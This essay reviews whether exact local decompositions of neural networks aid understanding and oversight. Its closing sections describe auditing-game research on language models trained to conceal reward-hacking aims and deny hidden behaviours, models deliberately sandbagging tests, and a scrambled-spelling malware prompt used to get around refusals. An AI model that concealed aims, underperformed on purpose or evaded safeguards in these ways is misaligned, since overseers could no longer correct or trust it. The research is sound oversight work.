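Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible change of variables is allowed, every suitable network implements every suitable algorithm for its task. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
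- At every layer, some activations would produce any given output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The result is possible roughly because of the second and third assumptions. Since the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated translation can recover it, compute what the algorithm would do and set the activations to produce the right answer. Most of the algorithm is then in the translation instead of the network. So high-level accounts also face a triviality problem, similar to that of the matrix *M*, which reproduced an output exactly only because someone had built the output into it.

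Sutter and colleagues also tested this on Pythia language models. They trained translations to link the models to an algorithm that solves the indirect-object task by outputting the name that is not repeated. They then swapped activations between sentences and counted how often the model gave the answer that the algorithm predicted. With a flexible enough translation, the match was perfect even for untrained models with random weights. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

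However, the flexible translation failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues suggest that generalisation may separate a real understanding of a model from memorising examples. Geiger and colleagues agree. They accept that the contrived mappings technically count as implementations, because the mappings let someone control the network in the way the algorithm describes, but they think an explanation should also help people predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, a child who really uses the equality-checking algorithm on shapes and faces should also manage shapes and arrows.

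Geiger and colleagues add that if we only wanted to explain one fixed behaviour of one system, it would be hard to ask for more than causal abstraction provides. We want explanations to generalise because we want to know about cases nobody has observed, as an approver does.

This test is still needed when only linear translations are allowed. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even rotations can produce spurious features. Suppose one direction in a model's activations controls whether the next verb is singular (−1) or plural (+1). Another unit records the subject's gender as −2 or +2 but has no effect on anything. A researcher chooses the direction halfway between the two and copies the activation along it from a sentence with a singular feminine subject (+2) into one with a singular masculine subject (−2). This adds half of the gender difference of 4 to the number direction, which rises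 from −1 to +1 and makes the verb plural. The result wrongly suggests that gender controls the verb.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a high-level model can also agree exactly with a network under interventions without showing where the network represents each of the model's variables. At the opposite extreme, every circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself by the definition in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), but nobody learns anything from that interpretation.

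### Why leave things out?

Some philosophers argue that an explanation can be better because it omits or even distorts detail. A standard derivation of Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, assumes that gas molecules never collide with one another, although they collide constantly. Strevens thinks this false assumption is useful because it indicates that collisions make no difference to the law. Catherine Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods", because they draw attention to features that the model shares with reality. Potochnik goes further and allows idealisations to ignore factors that do affect the outcome, if this helps people see a causal pattern they care about. For example, a biologist who wants to isolate the effect of natural selection may ignore chance by assuming an infinite population, although chance affects every real one.

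Fleisher applies this idea to explainable AI. Critics object that many tools explain a network with a simpler model that works quite differently. Fleisher replies that such a model can provide understanding the way a scientific idealisation does. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh 2024) sets a stricter condition called "bounded factivity", which accepts an approximate explanation if its users state its limits and test its reliability. Oh writes about models that help scientists learn about the world and excludes generative models, but the condition seems at least as important for an overseer.

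Proportionality is a more precise reason to omit detail. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon pecks at anything red and happens to see something scarlet. "It pecked because the object was red" seems a better explanation than "It pecked because the object was scarlet". *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* explains that a good causal variable groups together only states that have the same effect, and that the coarsest such variable is best. All shades of red make the pigeon peck and no other colours do, so "red or not red" is the right division. The red explanation is also more informative than the scarlet one, because "red things make it peck" implies that scarlet things do, but not vice versa.

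The equality-checking circuit meets this standard. It groups (1, 0) with (0, 1) because they have the same effect on the answer, so it loses nothing relevant to the answer. In such cases, a high-level account explains more than a list of activations because it leaves out differences that don't affect the answer. The account would not explain more if it were also wrong about some inputs.

People often go further and drop differences that do matter a little. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, call this lossy compression. Suppose one brand of cigarette is slightly more likely than others to cause lung cancer. Someone deciding whether to smoke has no use for that fact, so "smoking causes lung cancer" is good enough. Woodward replied that this differs from describing a gas by its temperature and pressure, where almost nothing relevant is lost. He accepted that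 people make real trade-offs too, but doubted there is one correct way to make them.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a formula that could be used to compare such trade-offs. An explanation's score is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the observed data, minus its complexity. Suppose a network gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers. A full table of them takes 1,000 bits and is always right, so it scores −1,000. A 100-bit rule that is right 95 per cent of the time loses about 286 bits for its mistakes and 100 for its length, so it scores higher, at about −386.

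Geiger and colleagues give a further reason to prefer an imperfect account. Suppose a network follows the equality-checking circuit except on one pair of objects, which it treats as matching when they differ. An algorithm with a special exception for that pair would describe the network perfectly. But if we keep the simpler algorithm, we can say that the network gave the wrong answer because it misrepresented the pair. Under the exact description, no output counts as a mistake, because every output is what the algorithm was supposed to produce.

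### What the remainder may hide

The 100-bit rule's score doesn't depend on which 50 answers it gets wrong, and those 50 could include the only ones that matter to an overseer. Averages such as variance explained have the same weakness. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one input in 100,000, and its activations vary about as much on those inputs as on others. A dictionary that captured none of the variation on those inputs would lose only about 0.001 percentage points of explained variance.

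A dictionary is also likely to do badly on rare inputs. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. In the attribution graph, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term. The researchers could see features related to refusal at the start of the answer, but could not trace them back to anything in the request. They note that the prompt was unlike the transcoder's training text. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often write such prompts on purpose.

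A label can also hide what a feature responds to. Relying on example texts, Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature was active whenever a sum ends in 5. It is actually active when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Anyone using the first label would wrongly expect the feature to be active for 7 + 8. The researchers could correct the label because they could test every sum, but nobody can test every request that a model might refuse.

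An explanation may also depend on an inactive feature. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why it confidently answers a question without having the relevant information, we would need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graphs normally include only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, but they had to know which comparison to make.

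Strevens's account of idealisation suggests testing whether each of these omissions makes a difference to the fact being explained. Physicists can show that collisions make no difference to Boyle's law. In a network, researchers can remove or change the error terms and see whether the output stays the same. The omissions in the 18-layer model did make a difference, because without error terms it matched the original's most likely next token on only half of the prompts. If a model passes on every prompt tested, the idealisation is justified for those outputs, but not for untested prompts.

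How much loss is acceptable also depends on who uses the explanation. A regulator deciding which cigarette brands to allow must consider small differences that a smoker can ignore. Similarly, a developer who wants to know how Haiku usually adds numbers can accept errors that someone investigating the malware request could not. An exact local decomposition of Haiku's refusal would need no error terms, because it uses the model's own weights. It would trace every part of the output back to the scrambled words, but it would give only unlabelled numbers and leave the attention weights unexplained.

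## Can many local decompositions be combined into a general account?

An exact decomposition of Haiku's refusal would cover only that one prompt, so an obvious next step is to compute many decompositions. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* ends by proposing that researchers compute the detached Jacobian for many next-token predictions in a dataset and look for patterns in the matrices. Each matrix would still be correct only at its own input, so the collection would explain more than the individual matrices do only if something connects them.

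### What makes a collection more than a list

The network that returns the larger of its two inputs has such a connection. Its four regions share only two maps, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a thousand decompositions of this network would only repeat those two maps. The rule "use (1, 0) if *x*₁ exceeds *x*₂, and (0, 1) otherwise" is general because it gives the right map even for inputs that nobody has tried, and no single decomposition contains it.

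Philip Kitcher argues that explanation is unification, and that the best explanations derive many facts from few argument patterns. An argument pattern is a template with blanks and instructions for filling them in. For example, physicists can put the forces and masses for a pendulum, a planet or a cannonball into the same Newtonian template and derive how each one moves. The instructions have to be strict. Otherwise "God wants it to be the case that ___, and whatever God wants is the case" would unify everything, because any fact fits the blank.

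Golden's decompositions all fit one template: the input is *x*, the output is *J* times the input, and so the output is *y*. This template is much stricter than the one about God, since the input and the weights determine *J*. But every new prompt needs a new *J*, and the only method given for finding it is to run the network on that prompt. In the larger-of-two network, by contrast, *J* can be only one of two maps, and comparing two numbers shows which one applies.

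The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld defends a related view, that understanding something means having compressed information about it in a usable form. A collection of detached Jacobians does badly by this measure. In Llama 3.2 3B, an eight-token prompt produces eight matrices with about 75 million numbers in total, so after about 40 such prompts the collection contains as many numbers as the model has weights. If researchers kept only the largest piece of each matrix, the collection would reach that size after about 61,000 prompts, but the sums would no longer be exact. To make the collection smaller than the network, they would have to find structure that many of the matrices share.

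Golden's comparison of 100 short phrases is a first attempt to find such regularities. In 21 of them, the leading output directions in both Llama and Qwen decoded to common words that could come next, such as "the", "a" and "what" after "To see". This regularity is real but weak, because any good language model has to favour likely next words. It also doesn't let anyone work out the matrix for a new phrase.

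### Averaging the maps

The simplest way to combine maps is to average them. If the two inputs of the larger-of-two network are equally likely to be the larger, the average map is (0.5, 0.5). This map is wrong whenever the inputs differ. At (3, 1), for example, it gives 2 instead of 3. If *x*₁ is the larger in three cases out of four, the average becomes (0.75, 0.25), although the network is the same.

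An average can still be useful for purposes other than reproducing the output. Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which averages ordinary Jacobians over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer. Researchers multiply a layer's activations by this matrix, then score the result the same way the model scores its own output. This gives a ranked list of words that the activations make the model likely to say, either next or later. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

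The researchers average Jacobians across prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it is using that word in that context. Averaging isolates the tendency, but an explanation of a particular output also needs the context. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, calls the lens crude and predicts that it will miss some concepts and falsely detect others. The reviewer found some of the interventions convincing, such as those showing that replacing the unspoken country inside the model could change its answer to questions like "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?" But the reviewer sees the lens as a way to find a model's variables, and doesn't expect it to reveal much about how the model computes them.

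### Grouping linear regions

Combining maps exactly is easier in ReLU networks, where all the inputs in a region share a map. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* points out that a network has a finite number of on-off patterns, so in a large enough set of inputs, some must share a pattern. In practice this guarantees very little, since even 100 units have about 10³⁰ possible patterns. Researchers therefore need to group regions as well as inputs.

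*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposed this, treating polytopes as the atoms of a network and groups of them as its molecules. The paper makes three predictions:

- A direction in the activations that responds to several unrelated things overlaps with several groups of polytopes, each with a single meaning.
- Boundaries between polytopes reflect boundaries between meanings. To study this, the researchers moved gradually between the activations for different images and measured how densely the boundaries were packed.
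- Polytopes determine where a feature's direction can be relied on.

If the last prediction is right, a feature's label has a limited range, just as a region-exact map does.

Grouping regions preserves exactness if their maps are identical, but not if the maps are only similar. The groups also need a short rule for membership, like the comparison of *x*₁ with *x*₂. If the groups had irregular boundaries, the rule could be as long as the list of regions. The paper also includes groups of texts from GPT-2 small, but that model's gates are smooth, so strictly speaking it has no linear regions to group.

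### Separating fixed connections from activations

Features are another possible source of reusable parts. For a model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, start from a formula for how much an earlier feature contributes to a later one:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × connection between the two

The connection measures how well the direction the earlier feature writes matches the direction the later one reads. It depends only on the transcoders' weights. This is close to what Kitcher wanted, because the same number applies to every input and only the activation has to be filled in.

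Many of these connections never matter. There are far more features than dimensions, so the directions of unrelated features overlap, even if the features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues tried to deal with this interference by averaging contributions over a dataset. But the averages often differed greatly from the raw connections, which made the results depend on the choice of dataset.

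The formula also leaves out attention and normalisation. Including them puts a Jacobian with frozen gates in the middle of the connection, so the connection is no longer the same for every input.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues respond with two methods. The first, WeightLens, uses only unusually strong connections. It lists the tokens that best match a feature, adds tokens from strongly connected earlier features, and runs the model to check that each token activates the feature. Its descriptions are at least as good as those from existing methods for features that respond to particular words regardless of context, but it can't describe features that depend on context.

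The second method, CircuitLens, is for those features and combines local attributions directly. It samples 100 inputs that activate a feature, records which earlier features and attention heads contributed each time, and groups the inputs by how much their contributors overlap. If A, B and C contributed on one input and B, C and D on another, the inputs share two of four contributors, an overlap of 0.5. A language model then describes each group and merges the descriptions.

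CircuitLens does on a small scale what Golden proposed. Its groups are more informative than a list because they show which parts recur together. But the groups come from a sample, so a new input may not fit any of them. The final wording also depends on a language model, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues themselves warn that this replaces one black box with another.

### Decomposing the weights

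A network's weights are the same for every input, so pieces of the weights could recur even if local maps do not. The startup Goodfire published a method based on this idea in May 2026. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, call it adversarial parameter decomposition. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes another. Training pushes the pieces towards four properties:

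- They add up to the original weights, with a leftover term for any difference.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- The needed pieces give the right output whichever of the others researchers remove, wholly or partly.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

A separate network estimates how important each piece is for each token. The method then removes pieces with low estimated importance, both at random and in the combinations that an optimiser finds most damaging. Removing all of them at once would be too weak a test, because their effects can cancel. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, while removing only one changes it.

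This stricter test should allow researchers to combine accounts of different inputs. Braun and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate piece for every training input. Each piece reproduces the output for its own input and counts as unimportant for all the others. This lookup table is as accurate and uninformative as the trick matrix *M*. It fails the test because switching on pieces that belong to other inputs ruins the output. If a decomposition passes, researchers can pool the pieces needed for two inputs, and the pooled set will give approximately the right output for both.

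Local maps can't be pooled in this way. Adding the maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which returns 4 at (3, 1) instead of 3. But the units of the larger-of-two network can be pooled. The network needs its first two units at (3, 1) and only the second at (1, 3), and a network with just those two units correctly returns 3 for both inputs. This works because each ReLU recomputes its gate for every input, whereas the gates in a local map are fixed.

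### Results on a small language model

Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which only about 10,000 were ever important. An average token needed 205. The 10,000 pieces together may be no shorter than the weights, because each consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers. That makes between 15 and 38 million numbers in total, compared with about 28 million in the matrices. The description of each input is shorter, however, because it needs only about 2 per cent of the shared pieces.

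With all the pieces in place, the model predicted text almost as well as the original. With only the important ones, it did about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. Its predictions became far worse when the optimiser searched for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces to remove. The KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions match, was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search and 40 after 320. Some of these combinations therefore matter a great deal, and Braun and colleagues say it is unclear whether the decomposition is robust enough for combining local accounts. They also think complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because an optimiser can exploit random interference from parts the model isn't using.

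The decomposition lost less accuracy than transcoders for the same model at a given number of active parts. Some of this advantage came from a difference in training goals. When the researchers gave all the methods the same goals, the decomposition no longer did best on every test, but it did better when the test differed from the training goal. Its parts were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, and they did not keep splitting into narrower ones. When the researchers made eight times as many parts available, the decomposition used about as many as before, whereas larger transcoders used more features.

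The method can also help explain attention weights, which attribution graphs usually hold fixed. It writes each attention score as a sum over pairs of query and key pieces. One pair is active on nearly every token and makes several heads attend to the tokens just before the current one. Removing its query piece greatly reduced this attention, while removing most other query pieces had very little effect.

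Accounts of different outputs can overlap substantially when the sentences are similar. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and the researchers' account of this prediction contains 150 pieces. Of these, 95 appear at the same positions in the account of "his" after "The prince lost", including a pathway from "lost" that favours a pronoun. The pieces that carry the information that a princess is female appear only in the first account. This is good evidence of reuse, since most pieces are shared and the accounts differ where the sentences do.

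The same example shows that short accounts can mislead. Six pieces alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, more than the full model did. But when the optimiser chose how much of the other pieces to keep, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces are enough to produce the word, but they do not suppress pathways that favour other words. Even with the 150-piece account, the probability fell to 0.443 in this test.

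Braun and colleagues also used the decomposition to edit the model by hand. They found a piece that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and changed the direction it writes so that the model would continue with "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects elsewhere. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the same weight matrix. An adapter trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit on nearby text but more on text in general. One trained on 947 examples did better on both. The researchers call their example cherry-picked, since the model had several pieces for emoticons.

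The accounts of single predictions are still partly local. Braun and colleagues use gradients at a single input to measure how strongly one piece influences another, and nobody can compute the output from the resulting graph without the model. They also point out that a short list of weights is not the same as a short description of the computation, and that they have no general measure of how simple a piece is. The model they studied is small, with less than a fortieth as many parameters as Llama 3.2 3B, which is itself small by current standards.

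### Separating paths from a remainder

Another approach divides a network into paths from input to output. Each layer of a language model adds its output to the residual stream. If the layers were linear, the final output could be written as a sum with one term for each path. Suppose the input is 10, the first layer adds half of what it receives, and the second adds a fifth. The output is then 10 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 18. The four terms come from the direct path, the path through the first layer alone, the path through the second alone, and the path through both. The terms from these four paths add up to the output for any input, so this account is exact and general.

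Real layers are nonlinear, so a layer's response to a sum differs from the sum of its responses to the parts. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, approximate a layer around each part separately and take a weighted average. Each approximation is a jet, which is a Taylor expansion cut off after a chosen number of terms. Anything the average misses goes into a remainder:

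output = path 1 + path 2 + … + remainder

This equation holds for every input, but only because the remainder is whatever makes it hold.

Networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU need no remainder, as long as the weights in the average can change with the input. Suppose a unit receives 3 from one part and −1 from another, so its total input is 2 and it outputs 2. At that total, the tangent to ReLU at 3 gives 2 and the tangent at −1 gives 0, so all the weight must go on the first. If the second part is −5 instead, the total is −2 and the unit outputs 0. The tangents now give −2 and 0, so all the weight must go on the second. Choosing the weights requires knowing whether the unit is on, so they contain the same information as the gate.

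Chen, Xu and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 7 billion parameters. They evaluated short paths on every token in the vocabulary and produced tables of the tokens that tend to follow each one. They needed no dataset, and the tables cover every possible input to those paths, which no collection of local decompositions could do. In OLMo 7B, for example, one path through an MLP layer promotes adding "-ing" to the current word.

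The researchers also compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, which further training had made safer. On a standard test of toxic language, the score fell from 21.25 to 0, but the weight on toxic word pairs in the tables barely fell, from 0.0345 to 0.0338. The researchers conclude that the training hid toxic associations without erasing them. The tables alone are weak evidence for this, because the training may have changed longer paths that the tables omit. But the researchers also used prompts designed to provoke toxic text, and on the hardest of these, toxicity fell only from 88 to 84 per cent.

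The sum of the paths was usually close to the models' actual scores, but this doesn't show that a few short paths capture most of what a model does. A network with 32 layers has more than four billion paths. The expansion also isn't unique, and adding more terms to the jets doesn't always shrink the remainder.

### What each approach gives up

| Approach | What it gives up | Language models studied |
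|---|---|---|
| Averaging local maps | Exactness, and the context of each output | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Grouping linear regions | Brevity if the groups are exact, exactness if they are not | GPT-2 small |
| Fixed connections between features | Exactness, and coverage of features that depend on context | GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B |
| Decomposing the weights | Some accuracy, and brevity for the model as a whole | A model with 67 million parameters |
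| Jet expansions | Coverage, because most paths go unexamined | Models with up to 7 billion parameters |

Only averaging has been demonstrated here on a large commercial model, and of these approaches it gives the least information about how a particular output came about. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku reuse features across prompts, but they take the attention weights from each prompt as given. In the larger-of-two network, comparing *x*₁ with *x*₂ is enough to set the gates, but none of this work supplies a similarly short rule for a large transformer. Decomposing the weights comes closest because it breaks attention scores into reusable parts, but so far it has done this only in a very small model.

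## Do such accounts help people understand and oversee a network?

An account that covers many inputs helps an overseer only if a person can work with it, and even an account of a single input may help. Philosophers disagree about what understanding requires, but several of their views imply that understanding should be evident in what people can predict, correct or detect. Researchers have run experiments on all three abilities.

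### What it takes to understand

Strevens holds that a person understands why something happened by grasping a correct explanation of it. The philosopher Kareem Khalifa, as Páez reports, holds that understanding is knowledge of explanations. On Khalifa's view, understanding comes in degrees and improves as a person's knowledge becomes more like that of a scientist who has compared an explanation with its plausible rivals.

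Henk de Regt objects that one can know a cause without understanding its effect. A student may know that global warming happens because there is more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. To understand the warming, the student would also need to grasp how the gas causes it, which requires a model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect.

De Regt therefore treats understanding as a skill. Scientists have it if they can foresee roughly what a theory implies without working out the exact numbers. For instance, someone who pictures a gas as fast-moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. De Regt doesn't require the theory to be strictly true, and he thinks standards of intelligibility change. In the seventeenth century, physicists found only pushes and collisions intelligible, but Newton's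 success led them to accept forces that act at a distance.

Suppose an overseer receives the detached Jacobian for one prompt in Llama 3.2 3B. The matrix for a single token has about 9.4 million entries, which would take 109 days to read at one entry per second. By Strevens's standard, she has a true description that she can't grasp, and even after reading every entry she would still have to work out which ones made a difference. By Khalifa's, she knows that the matrix gives the right output but can't say why it is a better account than the many other matrices that give the same output. De Regt's standard is the hardest for her to meet. She can multiply the matrix by the input to get an output she already had, but she can't say even roughly what the model would do with another prompt.

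Now suppose a program reads the matrix for her and reports that the word "bridge" contributed most to the model's answer. She grasps this immediately. On Strevens's and Khalifa's accounts, the report gives her understanding only if it correctly explains the answer. It may not, because the word that contributed most is not necessarily what made the difference. De Regt would ask whether she can now predict anything.

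A program could answer all of a person's "what if" questions about a network by rerunning it on changed inputs. On Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's view, which Páez adopts, the person would understand the network only if she could work out such answers herself. Páez adds that people can also show understanding by fixing a system, improving it or gaming it.

### Does the inside of a model matter?

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand something in the world. One of Sullivan's examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which puts two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest free square only if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind, yet the coins still end up segregated.

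Schelling's model shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences. Using it to explain why real cities are segregated requires evidence that people move because of such preferences. Knowing which programming language someone used to run the model, or whether they used a computer at all, adds nothing to the explanation. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to the world "link uncertainty", and argues that it limits our understanding more than a model's opacity does.

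Sullivan compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand which moles need a biopsy.
- Another predicts diseases from medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the tests reveal little about who is at risk. This suggests that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and so explains less about disease.
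- A third guesses people's sexual orientation from dating photographs. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it also picked up on grooming and on how people pose for such pictures. Sullivan concludes that it explains nothing about the origins of sexual orientation.

A doctor who wants to understand skin cancer would therefore learn almost nothing from a matrix for one photograph. A summary could help a little by showing whether the network's output depended on the mole or on something beside it. Sullivan agrees that users need such high-level knowledge to rule out a network that relies on the wrong features.

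The argument is less reassuring for someone overseeing a language model. Sullivan accepts that opacity can prevent people from understanding how a model works, and whether a model tends to deceive is a question about the model. Evidence about the outside world can't settle that question the way medical research can support a mole classifier. Sullivan (2022) also argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that the risk of harm from a wrong conclusion raises the standard for both transparency about the model and outside validation.

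### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Early experiments were encouraging. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, introduced LIME, which approximates a model near one input by fitting a linear model to its outputs on altered versions of that input. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its classifications, including a husky in snow that it labelled a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after LIME highlighted the parts of each image that mattered to the classification. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

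The students could recognise this flaw as soon as they saw it, and the study had no comparison group. Kästner and Crook accept that LIME helps people judge which of two classifiers is better, but deny that it lets people predict what a system will do in new situations.

Larger and better controlled studies have found smaller benefits. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation, including LIME, on models that classified text or tables of data. Participants predicted a model's outputs before and after studying explanations. They either predicted outputs for new inputs, or saw an input with its output and explanation and predicted what the model would do if the input changed. The study collected more than 2,000 responses. LIME clearly helped participants predict outputs for tables, and a method based on similar examples helped them predict the effect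 of changing an input, but the study found little clear evidence that anything else worked. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help them.

When Hase and Bansal asked people to predict a model's output for an input, they withheld the explanation for that input because it could reveal the answer. An exact local decomposition would always reveal it, since its contributions add up to the output. Tests of such decompositions on people would need the same precaution.

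*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) is the closest existing test of an exact linear account. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, such as how much each bathroom added to the price, while others saw only its predictions.

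People who could see the coefficients of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output. However, seeing the coefficients made people worse at noticing when a model made a large mistake, such as on an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect information overload. These participants saw at most eight coefficients, which were correct for every apartment, whereas a detached Jacobian has millions of entries that are correct for only one prompt.

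Other studies also found that people have trouble using local explanations to detect faults. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling image classifiers, some of which were defective. The testers failed to identify the defective ones from maps of which pixels mattered, and relied mainly on whether the predicted labels looked right. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin et al., 2022) tested similar maps on 1,150 people in three settings and found that the maps' usefulness varied widely by setting.

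Having a language model present the explanation doesn't remove the problem. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), He and colleagues gave about 300 people explanations of an AI system's advice, either on a dashboard or through a conversation. The conversation group understood the system better and trusted it more. But both groups followed the system's advice too often, and people did so even more when a language model ran the conversation. An overseer given a fluent summary of a matrix could easily make the same mistake.

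No published experiment seems to have tested whether exact linear decompositions of language models help people. Golden's lists of decoded words show what one researcher could read from the matrices, but not whether another reader could predict anything with them. In a fair test, people would predict which change to a prompt would alter the next word. One group would see the decoded matrices and another only the prompt and the output. A third group should see a decomposition based on the trick matrix *M*, which also reproduces the output exactly. If the third group did as well as the first, exactness could not be what helped.

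### Looking for a planted aim

Overseers of language models often want to know whether a model is concealing an aim. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and others try to find it. Unlike in most real investigations, the organisers know the right answer and can score the results.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that score its answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such errors, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these errors and to hide that it was doing so. Afterwards, it also exploited others that appeared only in the documents.

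Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data and tried prompts designed to expose the aim. This is good evidence that access helps, but it does not show how much the weights contributed, because those teams also had the training data. With only four teams, differences in skill could also have affected the result.

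Later work replaced the human auditors with AI agents. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues reported that an agent found the same model's aim in 13 per cent of attempts. Pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised the figure to 42 per cent.

In *AuditBench*, a broader comparison, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny having it. They then gave an investigating agent different sets of tools. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used only prompts and answers. The most effective of these had another model write many varied prompts for the suspect model, so that the agent could compare the replies.

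Some tools that produced useful evidence when tested alone did not help the agent find the behaviour. An agent may fail to use a tool when it should, or fail to pick out the useful part of the tool's output. The same could happen with an exact decomposition, because it contains a lot of correct information but doesn't show which parts are relevant.

The two sets of results are compatible because the tests differed. The human team that had only prompts and answers failed to find one well-hidden aim, while *AuditBench* averages over many behaviours and tests an agent rather than people. *AuditBench* also found that how easily a behaviour could be detected depended heavily on how researchers had planted it. A behaviour that arose by accident in ordinary training could be harder or easier to find than any of the planted ones.

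None of these audits relied on exact linear decompositions, and it is hard to see how an audit could start with one, because the auditor has to choose a prompt before decomposing the answer. If the prompt doesn't bring out the hidden aim, the decomposition accounts for an innocent answer. When a prompt does bring it out, the aim is usually easier to spot in the answer itself than in the decomposition.

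In another game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), some of the models deliberately underperformed on tests, and the auditors could not reliably identify them. Training a model on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden ability, but didn't explain any of the model's answers. It also sometimes improved honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

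### Assurance about a whole model

An approver has to judge what a model might do across all its uses, not just find a single planted flaw. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much that judgment has to cover. Its section on misalignment, which roughly means a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend, makes eight main claims. These include that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. Other claims concern the safeguards that would limit the damage if a model did misbehave.

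Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with experience of earlier models, experiments in deliberately training models badly, a review of how it trained the current models, and direct assessments of them. Nearly all of this evidence is about how models tend to behave, so exact decompositions of harmless answers would add little to it. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

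Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

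A model that is unable to cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whether or not anyone understands it, but this assurance will stop holding as models improve. Approvers would then need evidence about what the model is inclined to do. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the company's internal report, so they depended on what the company chose to write down. Examples missing from the public version made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

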